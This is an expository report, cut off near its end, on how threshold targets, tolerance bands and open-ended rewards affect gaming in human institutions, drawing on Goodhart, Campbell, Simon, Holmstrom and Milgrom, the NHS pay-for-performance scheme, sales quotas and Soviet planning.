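# Threshold targets, tolerance bands and gaming in human institutions

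## What a target can ask for: the most, enough, or a range

A performance target is a result, usually a number, that an institution asks a person, an office or another institution to reach. Examination boards set pass marks, health services set maximum waits, governments give central banks a rate of inflation to aim at, and farms pay pickers by the kilo. The farm's target is open-ended, since more fruit always earns more money. The others require only a result that is good enough. Under either kind of target, people sometimes improve the number without doing the work it is meant to measure. It is an open question whether they do so less when a good enough result is all the institution requires.

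The number in a target nearly always stands in for something else. A health ministry wants patients to get better and not to spend weeks worrying first. It cannot sit in on every consultation, so it collects waiting times. These cost little to record, officials can compare them across five hundred clinics, and clinic managers will find them hard to dispute. Inspectors could form a fuller judgement, but they cost more, and clinics can behave better than usual during a visit. A *measure* is a recorded figure, such as a waiting time, that someone uses to judge a person or an organisation in place of a goal that is harder to observe. *Gaming* means improving the measure in ways that do not serve the goal.

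### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two statements from the 1970s are the usual starting point. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made one of them in a speech at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* identifies the speech as "Problems of Monetary Management". Central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply to steer their economies, because money and spending had moved together in past data. In *goodharts law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that some loosening of the old relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. His law is that an "observed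 statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line". The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Suppose that bank deposits and spending have risen and fallen together for years, and the central bank now holds deposits down in order to hold spending down. Firms still want to borrow and banks still want to lend, so they use instruments that fall outside the official definition of a deposit. Deposits stay on target without anyone falsifying the figures, but spending continues and the old correlation disappears.

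The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, was more directly concerned with people. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in Hungary in 1974, and Dartmouth College issued it in 1976. The journal version (Campbell, 1979) contains what is now known as Campbell's law: the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

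Campbell counted these as two laws, and his police example shows why. Some American cities rated police departments by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could distort that number by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved the case. They could also distort both the number and the course of justice by trading lighter sentences for confessions. The more unsolved burglaries a burglar caught in the act confessed to, the lighter his sentence, and he very possibly confessed to some he had not committed. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote count had far more elaborate precautions than the census, yet people there trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because jobs and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

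Goodhart's and Campbell's laws both describe what happens once an institution relies on a number. As worded, they apply equally to an institution that rewards the highest figure it can get and one that stops rewarding improvement past some point.

### Three ways to respond to a target

Imagine a clinic whose patients are supposed to see a doctor within 14 days of asking for an appointment. Each month its funder looks at the share of patients seen in time. The share is 80 per cent, and the manager wants it higher.

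She might open an evening session and drop routine follow-up visits that help nobody. The recorded waits then fall because patients are actually waiting less. This is the improvement the funder hoped for.

She might instead keep the same hours and give the next free slots to patients on day 12 or 13. A patient on day 20 has already missed the deadline and goes to the back of the queue, because seeing a doctor tomorrow rather than in three weeks would not change the monthly share. Every appointment takes place and every record is accurate, but the clinic has moved waiting from one patient to another without regard to who is sicker. This is *effort diversion*, gaming that moves real work to the cases that count most for the measure.

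Or the receptionist might ask callers to ring back in a week and count the wait from the second call. A patient who waits 19 days is then recorded as waiting 12. This is *manipulation*, which changes the recorded figure without changing what it measures.

All three responses can lift the share from 80 to 95 per cent, and a funder who looks only at the share cannot tell them apart. They need different remedies, since an audit of the telephone log would expose the receptionist but find nothing wrong with the queue-jumping on day 13. Some cases are hard to classify. If a nurse rings each patient on day 13 and the clinic stops the clock at her call, the classification depends on what she does during the call. She has shortened the wait for half the callers if she settles their problems, but she has mostly changed the record if she just takes a name and promises a doctor later.

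### Four shapes of target

The shape of a target is the rule that turns the measure, *m*, into a reward, such as money, a licence, or being left alone by the inspectorate. Most institutional targets have one of four shapes.

A **maximising target** rewards every further improvement. In the simplest case,

reward = r × m

where *r* is a fixed rate. A fruit picker who earns 50 pence a kilo is working under this rule. The three-hundredth kilo of the day brings in the same 50 pence as the third, and at no point does another kilo stop paying.

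A **threshold target** rewards reaching a stated value, the *cutoff* (*c*), and nothing beyond it:

reward = B if m ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

In a driving theory test with 50 questions and a pass mark of 43, one more right answer gains the whole of *B* for a candidate who has 42. It gains nothing for a candidate who has 30, who fails either way, or for one who has 48, who passes either way. Where a lower figure is better, as with waiting times, the inequality is reversed.

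A **point target with a tolerance band** has a preferred value in the middle (*t*) and an interval on each side (of width *w*) within which the judge accepts a miss:

reward = B − k × |m − t|, less a penalty P if |m − t| > w

A bakery may aim for 800-gram loaves and accept any within 20 grams of that. The small number *k* expresses how much the owner minds an acceptable loaf that is slightly off target. An extra gram helps slightly on a 790-gram loaf and hurts slightly on an 810-gram one, where the bakery is giving dough away. It matters much more at 779 grams, where it makes the loaf acceptable, and at 820, where it causes the loaf to be rejected.

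In a **target range**, the interval itself is the target and no point inside it is better than another:

reward = B if a ≤ m ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

A food inspector who wants a café's fridge to be between 1 and 5 degrees has no preference within that range. Warming the fridge by one degree turns a fail into a pass at 0 degrees, makes no difference at 2 or 3, and turns a pass into a fail at 5.

The bakery's rule and the inspector's rule look much alike on paper, since "800 plus or minus 20" and "780 to 820" cover the same loaves. They differ in *k*. If the owner does not care where in the band a loaf falls, and a loaf outside it forfeits the entire reward, the two formulas give the same rewards. Whether the centre matters depends on the person judging, who often has never said.

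Economists call a cutoff where the reward jumps a *notch*, and one where only the rate of reward changes a *kink*. Suppose the tax rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent at an income of 50,000 pounds. A worker who earns one pound more than that keeps 60 pence of it instead of 80, which is a kink. If a childcare grant of 2,000 pounds also ends outright at that income, the same extra pound loses a parent the whole grant, which is a notch. The cutoff in a threshold target is a notch, and so is each end of a range. The tolerance band has a kink at its centre and a notch at each edge. The fruit picker's pay has neither, unless the farm refuses to pay for more than 200 kilos a day. Then her earnings climb to 100 pounds and go flat, with a kink at 200 kilos. This capped rate, like a pass mark, rewards her only for doing enough, but it does so without a jump, so a target can have a flat stretch without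 a sudden prize.

Real targets often combine these shapes. The clinic's funder checks each patient's wait against a 14-day cutoff. It might then pay the clinic for every extra percentage point of patients seen on time, which makes the target a threshold for each patient and a maximising one for the clinic. Or it might pay once, when the share reaches 90 per cent, which gives the manager two cutoffs to think about.

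### Satisficing

The theory of settling for enough developed separately from concerns about gaming. Economists had long modelled a chooser who knows all the options, can rank every outcome and works out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory (worth 1) and unsatisfactory (worth 0), then takes an option that is sure to lead to a satisfactory one. In a companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he argued that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimise. To satisfice is to choose an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best.

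Simon's own example was a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. Anyone would rather have 25,000 than 16,000, but Simon argued that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next, and that if extra money matters less and less to him, a simple yes or no is a fair approximation to what he wants. A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could compute the ideal price to hold out for, but most sellers don't know them, so they start high and adjust as offers come in. This can save a great deal of effort. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, it cut the possible continuations over the next sixteen moves from about a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to fewer than a hundred.

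*Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), describes the idea as a search combined with an *aspiration level*, the least that the chooser will accept. With experience, this level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are scarce. Simon later thought "the best so far" a better summary than "good enough". Artinger and colleagues conclude that people choosing for themselves usually do worse by satisficing than by optimising when they know all the options and their odds, but can do very well by satisficing when nobody could know them.

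A reward of 1 or 0 has the same form as a pass mark, and people under a pass mark can still have reason to cheat, unlike Simon's house seller. Simon was describing how people with limited information choose, not proposing a way to prevent gaming. His seller cannot game the price because it is the money he wants rather than a measure of something else, so he has no record to falsify and no judge to mislead. He also sets his own standard and can lower it when the offers disappoint him, whereas a candidate cannot lower a pass mark of 43. An institution that sets a cutoff fixes the reward but not how people pursue it. One candidate may stop revising when she feels fairly sure of 43, while another may put all her ingenuity into making a pass as near to certain as she can.

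### The question

In this report, *good-enough targets* are threshold targets, tolerance bands and ranges. The question is whether people game them less than they would game a maximising target on the same measure. The comparison has to hold both the measure and the stakes fixed, because an easy pass mark with little riding on it will show less gaming than a harsh bonus scheme for reasons unrelated to the shape of the target.

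One view is that a cutoff reduces gaming, because a person who has reached it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. Another is that a cutoff makes gaming worse among people just short of it, because the whole reward depends on a single value and they have a strong reason to reach it by any means. A third is that the shape of a target matters less than who controls the measure. On this view, people who can alter the measure or who produce it themselves will game a target of any shape, while everyone else will have to do the work.

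## The case that a good-enough target reduces gaming

Gaming nearly always has a drawback, whether time, the risk of discovery or the discomfort of deceiving people, and past a cutoff it brings no reward to make up for this. A candidate who is sure of passing the driving theory test has no reason to smuggle in notes for the remaining questions. By contrast, when fruit pickers are paid by the kilo, the fastest picker gains as much as the slowest from hiding stones at the bottom of the crate.

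### Effort and gaming under three kinds of reward

A small model gives an idea of how much gaming a cutoff removes, and what else goes with it. Suppose that a person's measure is the sum of her ability *a*, the real effort *e* she adds and the gaming *g* she adds:

m = a + e + g

Effort e costs her e²/2 and gaming g costs her γg²/2, so each further unit of either costs her more than the last. The parameter γ (gamma) is the cost of gaming relative to effort, and regular audits would raise it.

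Under a maximising target that pays *b* per unit, she adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it earns, and she does the same with gaming:

e = b and g = b/γ

Ability appears in neither formula, so the best performers game exactly as much as the worst.

Now replace the rate with a prize *B* for reaching a cutoff *T*. A person who already has *T* does nothing. A person who is short by *d* looks for the cheapest mix of effort and gaming that closes the gap, which is the one where a further unit of either would cost the same:

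g = d/(1 + γ) and e = γd/(1 + γ)

The mix costs her a total of γd²/(2(1 + γ)), and she tries for the target only if that is no more than *B*. Gaming makes up 1/(1 + γ) of her gain, the same share as under the maximising target. In this model, the shape of the target changes the amount of gaming but not its share of the gain.

Suppose 21 people have abilities 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, and γ is 1. At a rate of 1 per unit, each person adds one unit of effort and one of gaming, and so earns 2 more than she would by doing nothing. Now suppose the rule instead pays a prize of 2 for reaching a cutoff of 10. Eleven people already meet the cutoff. The person with ability 9 adds half a unit each of effort and gaming, and the person with ability 8 adds one unit of each. Reaching the cutoff would cost the person with ability 7 2.25, which is more than the prize, so neither she nor anyone below her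 tries. A third rule, the capped rate, pays 1 per unit up to a measure of 10 and nothing after that.

| Reward | People who respond | Total effort | Total gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit, no limit | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Prize of 2 for reaching 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 per unit up to 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The cutoff removes 93 per cent of both the gaming and the real effort. The stakes here are modest, and a larger prize would draw in people from further below the cutoff. An employer could get the same totals without a cutoff by lowering the open-ended rate from 1 to 1/14, so in the model so far, a cutoff has no special advantage. It reduces gaming because most people face a weak incentive, and whether that is good depends on what a strong incentive would have done to the rest of their work.

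### Unmeasured work and bad luck

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard argument for weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher can spend an hour on the basic skills that the test covers or on curiosity, writing and creative thinking, which it does not. Pay for scores may get more work out of her, but it also moves her hours towards the test. For a school that can measure only the basic skills, they derive the best rate of pay per unit of measured result:

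rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + a term for risk)

B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more tested teaching and a little more untested teaching. C₁₂ is how much an extra hour of one adds to the burden of the next hour of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the burden of untested teaching grows as the teacher does more of it. The risk term grows with the randomness of the scores and the teacher's dislike of uncertain income. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate of pay for scores is lower. It can fall to zero even when the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be higher.

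Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot easily measure his courtesy, attention to detail or advice, and a job with none of these is worthless to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality then leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the best contract contains no bonus. They add in a footnote that the same reasoning applies to manipulation: if a worker can waste effort on doctoring the measure, the employer should weaken the incentive until the loss from doctoring balances the gain in real work.

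Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages only partly supports threshold targets. They assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance, and justify this with their earlier result that linear pay is best when a worker can watch her running total and adjust as she goes. A teacher far above or far below a pass mark is in effect on a fixed wage, and is free to spend her hours on whatever the test leaves out. But a teacher just short of the mark has a very strong incentive to reach it, so in her case their argument would count against a cutoff.

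A cutoff with some slack also protects people from bad luck. Suppose a doctor gives 20 patients good care each year, and each has an 85 per cent chance of getting his blood pressure down to a healthy level. If the cutoff is 90 per cent, at least 18 patients must succeed, which will happen in only about 40 years out of 100. The doctor will miss the cutoff in most years despite her good care, and may start adjusting the readings to protect herself. If the cutoff is 70 per cent, she needs only 14 successes and will get them in about 98 years out of 100, so she almost never needs to adjust the readings. Central banks give a similar reason for the bands around their inflation targets.

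### Family doctors above and below the payment ceiling

The British National Health Service put much of this into practice in April 2004, when it began to pay family doctors by results. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework covered about 10,000 practices and made up 20 to 25 per cent of their income. Most of the clinical indicators were percentages, such as the share of patients with heart disease whose last blood pressure reading was 150/90 or lower. Payment on that indicator began at 25 per cent and rose steadily until 70 per cent, where it stopped rising. Each percentage point in that range was worth about 53 pounds to an average practice at 2005/6 prices. This is a capped rate, and the ceilings ranged from 50 to 90 per cent across indicators. The negotiators kept them below 100 partly so that doctors would not press treatment on patients it did not suit.

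For the same reason, doctors could exclude patients from the calculation. The permitted grounds included terminal illness, an allergy to the drug, and failure to come in after three invitations. The indicator was therefore

share = patients treated / (patients on the disease register − patients excluded)

A practice could raise its reported treatment rate by treating more people, but it could also manipulate the rate by excluding people without good grounds or leaving them off the register.

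*Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) followed 916 Scottish practices through the first two years of the contract. Practices were above the ceiling in 75.5 per cent of cases in the first year and 91.8 per cent in the second, counting each practice on each indicator as one case and giving more weight to the better-paid indicators. The average reported figure was 89 per cent for blood pressure in heart patients, where the ceiling was 70, and 76 per cent for beta blockers, a heart drug, where the ceiling was 50. Practices above the ceiling could have treated 11.8 per cent fewer patients without losing any money.

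In the model, people above the cutoff do nothing because only money motivates them. Gravelle and colleagues conclude that doctors also care about their patients. If each of the 21 people in the model would put in one unit of effort for its own sake, the open-ended rate produces 42 units of effort and 21 of gaming, while the prize produces 22.5 units of effort and 1.5 of gaming. Gaming's share of the gain therefore drops from a third to a sixteenth. The best argument for a good-enough target is that people past the cutoff still do real work because they care about it, but have no reason to game the measure by excluding patients.

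It is uncertain how far conscience explains the extra care. A practice cannot predict its year-end figure, so some of the excess may be a safety margin. Some may also come from routines such as sending reminders to all heart patients, which nurses would not stop at 70 per cent. The scheme's later history offers a partial check, because the health service dropped many indicators in 2014 and Scotland dropped the rest in 2016. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies of what followed. A year after payment ended, the typical indicator was 10.7 percentage points below its previous trend. The gap was 16 points for simple tasks such as recording blood pressure, but 3.2 points for treatments and immunisations. Payment seems to have supported record-keeping much more than treatment, which is roughly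 what one would expect if doctors cared about patients and disliked paperwork.

The ceiling also gave Gravelle and colleagues a way to detect gaming, since a practice above it gained nothing by excluding another patient. They sorted practices by where they had stood in the first year and looked at exclusions in the second, when the payment per point had risen by about three-quarters. Comparing practices within the same year would have been misleading, because excluding patients can itself lift a practice above the ceiling. Practices that had fallen short in the first year excluded 8.55 per cent of patients in the second, compared with an estimated 7.25 per cent without the incentive. When the researchers compared indicators within each practice, to rule out general differences between practices, the effect halved but remained clear.

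The gap of 1.3 points is about one exclusion in seven, although the paper's abstract gives a lower figure of 10.9 per cent. Some of the gap may be honest, because a practice above the ceiling has no financial reason to fill in the paperwork even for a patient who qualifies for exclusion. A practice below it will therefore record more exclusions without inventing any. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008) reported that a study of English practices led by Tim Doran, a health researcher at Manchester, found gaming by exclusion to be rare. The two findings are compatible, since an extra patient or so in every hundred is a small amount of gaming. It appeared among the practices that still had something to gain, which fits the first view.

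Above the ceiling, however, a practice that earned nothing more for treating additional patients could still earn more by registering them, because the value of each point rose with the number of patients on the disease register. Gravelle and colleagues found that practices above the ceiling in the first year reported 3.5 per cent more disease in the second than they otherwise would have. The evidence here is weaker, as the effect shrank and lost statistical significance in the comparison within practices, and some of the added patients must have had a real illness that had gone undiagnosed.

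The scheme also allows a test of the argument about unmeasured work. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues compared paid and unpaid kinds of care in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011). Unpaid care kept to its earlier trend in the first year but had fallen below it by 2006–7. Ho and colleagues, reanalysing the same 19 unpaid indicators, estimated a typical shortfall of 1.9 percentage points after three years. By then most practices were above most ceilings, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning they should have been free to turn their attention back to unpaid care. The ceilings did not prevent the shortfall, but it was small and could well have been larger without them. No uncapped scheme ran alongside for comparison.

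Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting*, calculated that in 8,407 English practices the share of the maximum payment earned exceeded the share of patients treated by 13.3 percentage points. They attributed about half of this gap to the ceilings and the rest to exclusions, and proposed raising every ceiling to 100 per cent while keeping the right to exclude. That would have paid practices for treating the last patients, some of whom had a great deal to gain. It would also have given nearly every practice the same reason to exclude patients as those that Gravelle and colleagues caught padding their exclusions. Consider a practice with 100 heart patients that has treated 85 and excluded 5. If it excludes one more, its share rises from 89.5 to 90.4 per cent. The extra exclusion earns nothing under a ceiling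 of 70, but about 30 pounds under a ceiling of 100.

The scheme had another cutoff, applied to each patient, where the reward did jump. A heart patient with a blood pressure of 150/90 counted as a success and one with 152/90 as a failure. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those from other times of the year, and were at the payment target.

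## The case that a cutoff concentrates gaming

Lowering a heart patient's blood pressure from 170/90 to 152/90 may take months of treatment, yet it earned a family practice nothing because the reading was still two points above the target. A nurse can often remove those two points by letting the patient sit quietly for ten minutes and measuring again. A cutoff attaches the entire reward to that last small step, and people will look for the easiest way to make it.

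### A bigger prize and a late choice

When the prize for reaching a measure of 10 was 2, only two of the 21 people in the model tried for it. If the prize is 50, all ten people below the cutoff try. Even the person with ability 0, who is 10 short, gains by trying, because closing the gap with 5 units of effort and 5 of gaming costs her 25. Together the ten add 27.5 units of gaming, compared with 21 under the open-ended rate of 1 per unit.

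They also add 27.5 units of effort, so gaming still makes up half the gain. Gaming can make up all of the gain if it comes last. Work has to come before the result, but people can often adjust a record afterwards. Suppose the ten people expected to reach the cutoff and find out on the last day that bad luck has left them between 1 and 10 short. It is too late to work harder. Closing a gap of *d* by gaming alone costs d²/2, which is 50 for the person who is 10 short, so it is just worthwhile even for her. All ten people close their gaps by gaming, which totals 55 units, and add no extra effort. Under the open-ended rate, a unit of gaming on the last day earns the same 1 whatever the result, so each person games by one unit as before.

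| Reward | Gaming chosen together with effort | Gaming chosen after the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit, no limit | 21 | 21 |
| Prize of 2 for reaching 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Prize of 50 for reaching 10 | 27.5 | 55 |

The first and last rows have different stakes, however. At 1 per unit, climbing from 0 to 10 is worth 10. At 5 per unit, the climb would be worth 50 and would produce 105 units of gaming and 105 of effort. The totals therefore depend more on the size of the prize than on its shape. The cutoff determines who games, and it is also why the late gaming comes with no work.

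### Why a straight line is harder to exploit

Economic theory did not always favour open-ended pay. If a worker chooses her effort once and the employer then sees the result, a cutoff can work almost perfectly. The employer pays a steady wage and threatens a severe penalty for a result so bad that a diligent worker would hardly ever produce it.

But most workers choose their effort every day and can see how they are doing. Suppose a saleswoman gets a bonus if she makes 100 sales in a year. If she has 100 by October, she can relax. If she has 60 in December, she can give up on the bonus and hold back orders until January to count towards the next one. If she has 97 on 20 December, she can win the bonus by bringing forward three of January's sales, with a discount if the customers hesitate. She would gain nothing from any of this on a commission of 50 pounds a sale, because each sale would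 earn her 50 pounds whenever she made it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved that straight-line pay is best for a worker like this, a result on which they later based their argument about teachers' pay. They assumed that her attitude to risk does not change as she earns more, and that luck follows a normal distribution. They trace the result partly to the worker's freedom of action, which lets her "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions" of the accounts. The result is about how she spreads her effort over the year. Straight-line pay does not stop her from inventing a sale, which earns her 50 pounds on any day.

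Jensen's *Paying People to Lie* (2003) made a similar case against the way companies pay their managers. In a typical scheme, a manager gets no bonus until she reaches a hurdle of about 80 per cent of the budgeted figure. She then gets a lump sum, and her bonus grows with performance up to a cap at about 120 per cent. A manager just short of the hurdle brings revenue forward and puts off expenses. If the hurdle is out of reach, she does the opposite and takes every write-off she can this year, since she has no bonus to lose and a worse result makes next year's easier to earn. Near the cap, she also pushes revenue into next year.

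Jensen describes a maker of heavy equipment that shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them, at great cost, in a warehouse near the customer so that its managers could book the sale in the right quarter. At another manufacturer, the managers announced in September that prices would rise by 10 per cent on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. By November they could see they would miss the bonus anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. The Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech-software company, booked 90 per cent of one quarter's revenue in 30 deals signed in its last nine days, and later had to cancel 21 of them. Jensen chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they do not show how common such behaviour is.

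Jensen also cites a laboratory experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people could lie about their own performance. Among people who had narrowly missed a goal, 48 per cent of reports were false when reaching it earned money, and 34.8 per cent were false when it earned nothing. Among people told to do their best, 14.8 per cent were false in similar circumstances. The experiment comes close to directly testing a cutoff against an open-ended target, although telling people to do their best is not the same as paying them a commission. It also suggests, as Jensen acknowledges, that a company which makes its bonus scheme linear but keeps announcing goals will still see some lying.

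### Sales that move to suit the bonus

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, looked for this behaviour in American company data from 1985 to 1992. Quotas and bonuses usually run over a company's financial year, and companies end that year in different months, so he could separate its effect from Christmas and other seasonal swings. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. Price movements and differences between industries were also consistent with people responding to their bonuses. But Oyer observed companies, not individual contracts, and the sales figures would look much the same if salespeople really did work harder in the last quarter and rest in the next.

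Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, had data on individual deals at a leading seller of enterprise software, the large and costly systems that companies run on. The commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales. Suppose she earns 2 per cent on her first 350,000 dollars of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on the rest, which are invented rates. Four deals of 350,000 dollars each earn her 28,000 dollars if she closes one per quarter, and 112,000 dollars if she closes all four in the same quarter.

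According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a commentary by a former software executive, Larkin's data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average size of about 350,000 dollars and an average discount of more than 30 per cent. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount they gave to close it in the quarter that paid them more. Salespeople charged significantly less when the timing favoured them, which cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, or between 21,000 and 28,000 dollars on an average deal.

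One reader of Kwak's article, who had spent 25 years in the industry, doubted that commissions were the main cause. In his experience, salespeople could not give a 30 per cent discount without approval from above, and executives chasing their own quarterly numbers pushed for the deals. If he is right, the gaming happens at a higher level but still depends on a deadline and a number. Kwak raised a different doubt, that the scheme might make salespeople work hard enough to cover its cost. The commission also kept rewarding further sales without a ceiling, so Larkin's study is evidence against bends in a reward and only indirectly against good-enough targets.

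Managers can also game a quota through the people under them. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2015) uses records from 244 firms to study sales managers close to their own quotas. These managers have a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas, even if the firm would rather not. Benson attributes 13 to 15 per cent of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers to this motive.

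Chrysler tried steeper steps in January 2001, when it began to pay its dealers by the share of a monthly sales target they reached. Jensen reports that they got nothing below about 75 per cent, 150 dollars a car up to 99 per cent, 250 dollars from 100 per cent and 500 dollars above 110 per cent. If each rate applied to every car sold that month, a dealer with a target of 100 cars raised its bonus from 14,850 to 25,000 dollars by selling the hundredth. In April, industry sales fell by about 10 per cent and Chrysler's fell by 18 per cent. Jensen attributes this to dealers who saw they would miss the target and put off sales until May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion about the rules, and one dealer said that colleagues who were missing the target had become cautious about ordering stock.

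*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports a later experiment with a manufacturer that paid dealers a large bonus for beating each of two monthly targets, one for each group of models. The experiment randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive the bonus either after the month or in advance, with the manufacturer taking back the advance if the dealer missed the target. Paying in advance seems to have lowered performance, although the estimates are imprecise. It should have made dealers try harder, because people usually mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. The paper also shows how fear of loss can strengthen the incentive to game. The targets and the sums were the same in both groups, so a cutoff may become more harmful just because missing it feels worse.

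### Targets that rise after a good year

Each year's result at a Soviet factory also helped to set the next year's target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the resulting trade-off between a higher reward now and a harder target later. The effect of such rising targets on behaviour is called the *ratchet effect*. Suppose a factory can build 120 tractors and its plan is 100. If it builds 120, the planners may ask for 120 next year, and one late delivery of steel will then cost the manager his bonus. If it stops at 102, he collects the bonus this year and probably next year too. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Ratchet Effect*, the bonus was worth 40 to 60 per cent of a manager's monthly salary.

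*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains that managers also misled the planners from the start, understating what their factories could do to get an easier quota. It analyses a reform, begun in 1971, that let each factory revise its own target before the year started. Suppose the planners propose 100 units and a bonus of 1,000 roubles. Each unit the factory adds to its target raises the bonus by 10 roubles, each unit it makes beyond the target earns 7, and each unit it falls short costs 13. A factory that knows it can make 110 units gets 1,100 roubles if it sets its target at 110, but only 1,070 if it stays at 100 or goes up to 120. A factory that is unsure of its output does best to choose a target it has a one in two chance of meeting, since (13 − 10)/(13 − 7) = 1/2.

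This reward has a bend at the target but no jump, and it makes an honest forecast the most profitable one. That counts against Jensen's advice to remove every bend. Weitzman wanted to keep targets because other factories needed to know in advance how many parts would arrive. He thought the reform clever but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. He also warned that it would only weaken the ratchet, since a factory that did conspicuously well could still expect a heavier burden later.

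A ratchet does not require a cutoff. An employer who cuts the piece rate after a good year gives workers the same reason to hold back. Ratchets do not always have this effect, however. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) reports annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, which found that targets rose after good results but that managers then thought the new targets were easier to reach. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market and hardly at all when there was.

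Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, asked whether the targets that Tony Blair's government introduced in 1998 had brought Soviet habits to British public services. Using documents and interviews with senior officials, he found all three classic kinds of gaming: the ratchet effect, the *threshold effect* and *output distortion*. In the threshold effect, a single target for everyone gives the best performers no reason to excel and may let them slip back towards it. Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of its purpose. *Performance targets*, a summary of work by Hood and Gwyn Bevan, gives an example from 2005, when the government wanted every patient to be offered an appointment with a family doctor within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book appointments more than two or three days ahead, so patients could no longer arrange a check-up for the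 following week.

The threshold effect is not inevitable, since some practices treated far more heart patients than their ceilings required. Hood also found that the officials in charge spent little on checking the data and took reported gains at face value. His cases therefore show the effect of a cutoff combined with weak auditing, and stricter checks might have reduced the gaming.

### Small prizes and figures that cannot move

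The case against cutoffs is weak when little depends on them. In the model, an open-ended rate produces 21 units of gaming. When people choose gaming and effort together, a cutoff produces more than that only if the prize exceeds 20. With a prize of 2, even people who can game after the result is known add only 3 units in total.

The case is also weak when nobody can change the figure late. Jensen accepts that bends in a bonus scheme do little harm where managers have few chances to shift results from one period to another. A longer period helps, because a dealer can put off a sale by 30 days more easily than by 90. After a bad April, Chrysler gave its dealers two more months to make up for a missed target. In a computer-marked driving theory test, a candidate who finishes with 42 correct answers and needs 43 has a strong motive to gain one more mark, but she can no longer change her score.

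## The case that control of the measure matters more than the target's shape

If the driving theory candidate with 42 correct answers marked her own paper, a pass mark of 43 would tempt her to add one mark, and a prize for every correct answer would tempt her to add eight. Changing the rule would change how many marks she was tempted to add, but having someone else mark the paper would stop her from adding any.

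On this view, gaming depends less on a target's shape than on how much is at stake, who keeps the record and how likely a false entry is to be discovered. Teachers who mark their own pupils' exams and governments that compile their own deficit figures both keep the records used to judge them. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, Gwyn Bevan, who helped to develop the ratings of English hospitals in the early 2000s, found that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important that people cannot easily manipulate. Where a target can only capture a proxy, gaming may undermine it.

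### When a false entry pays

Suppose that a false entry would gain a person *G*, that the chance of someone detecting it is *p*, and that she would lose *F* if caught, including any bonus she had to hand back. If she cares only about money, she will make the entry when

G > p × F

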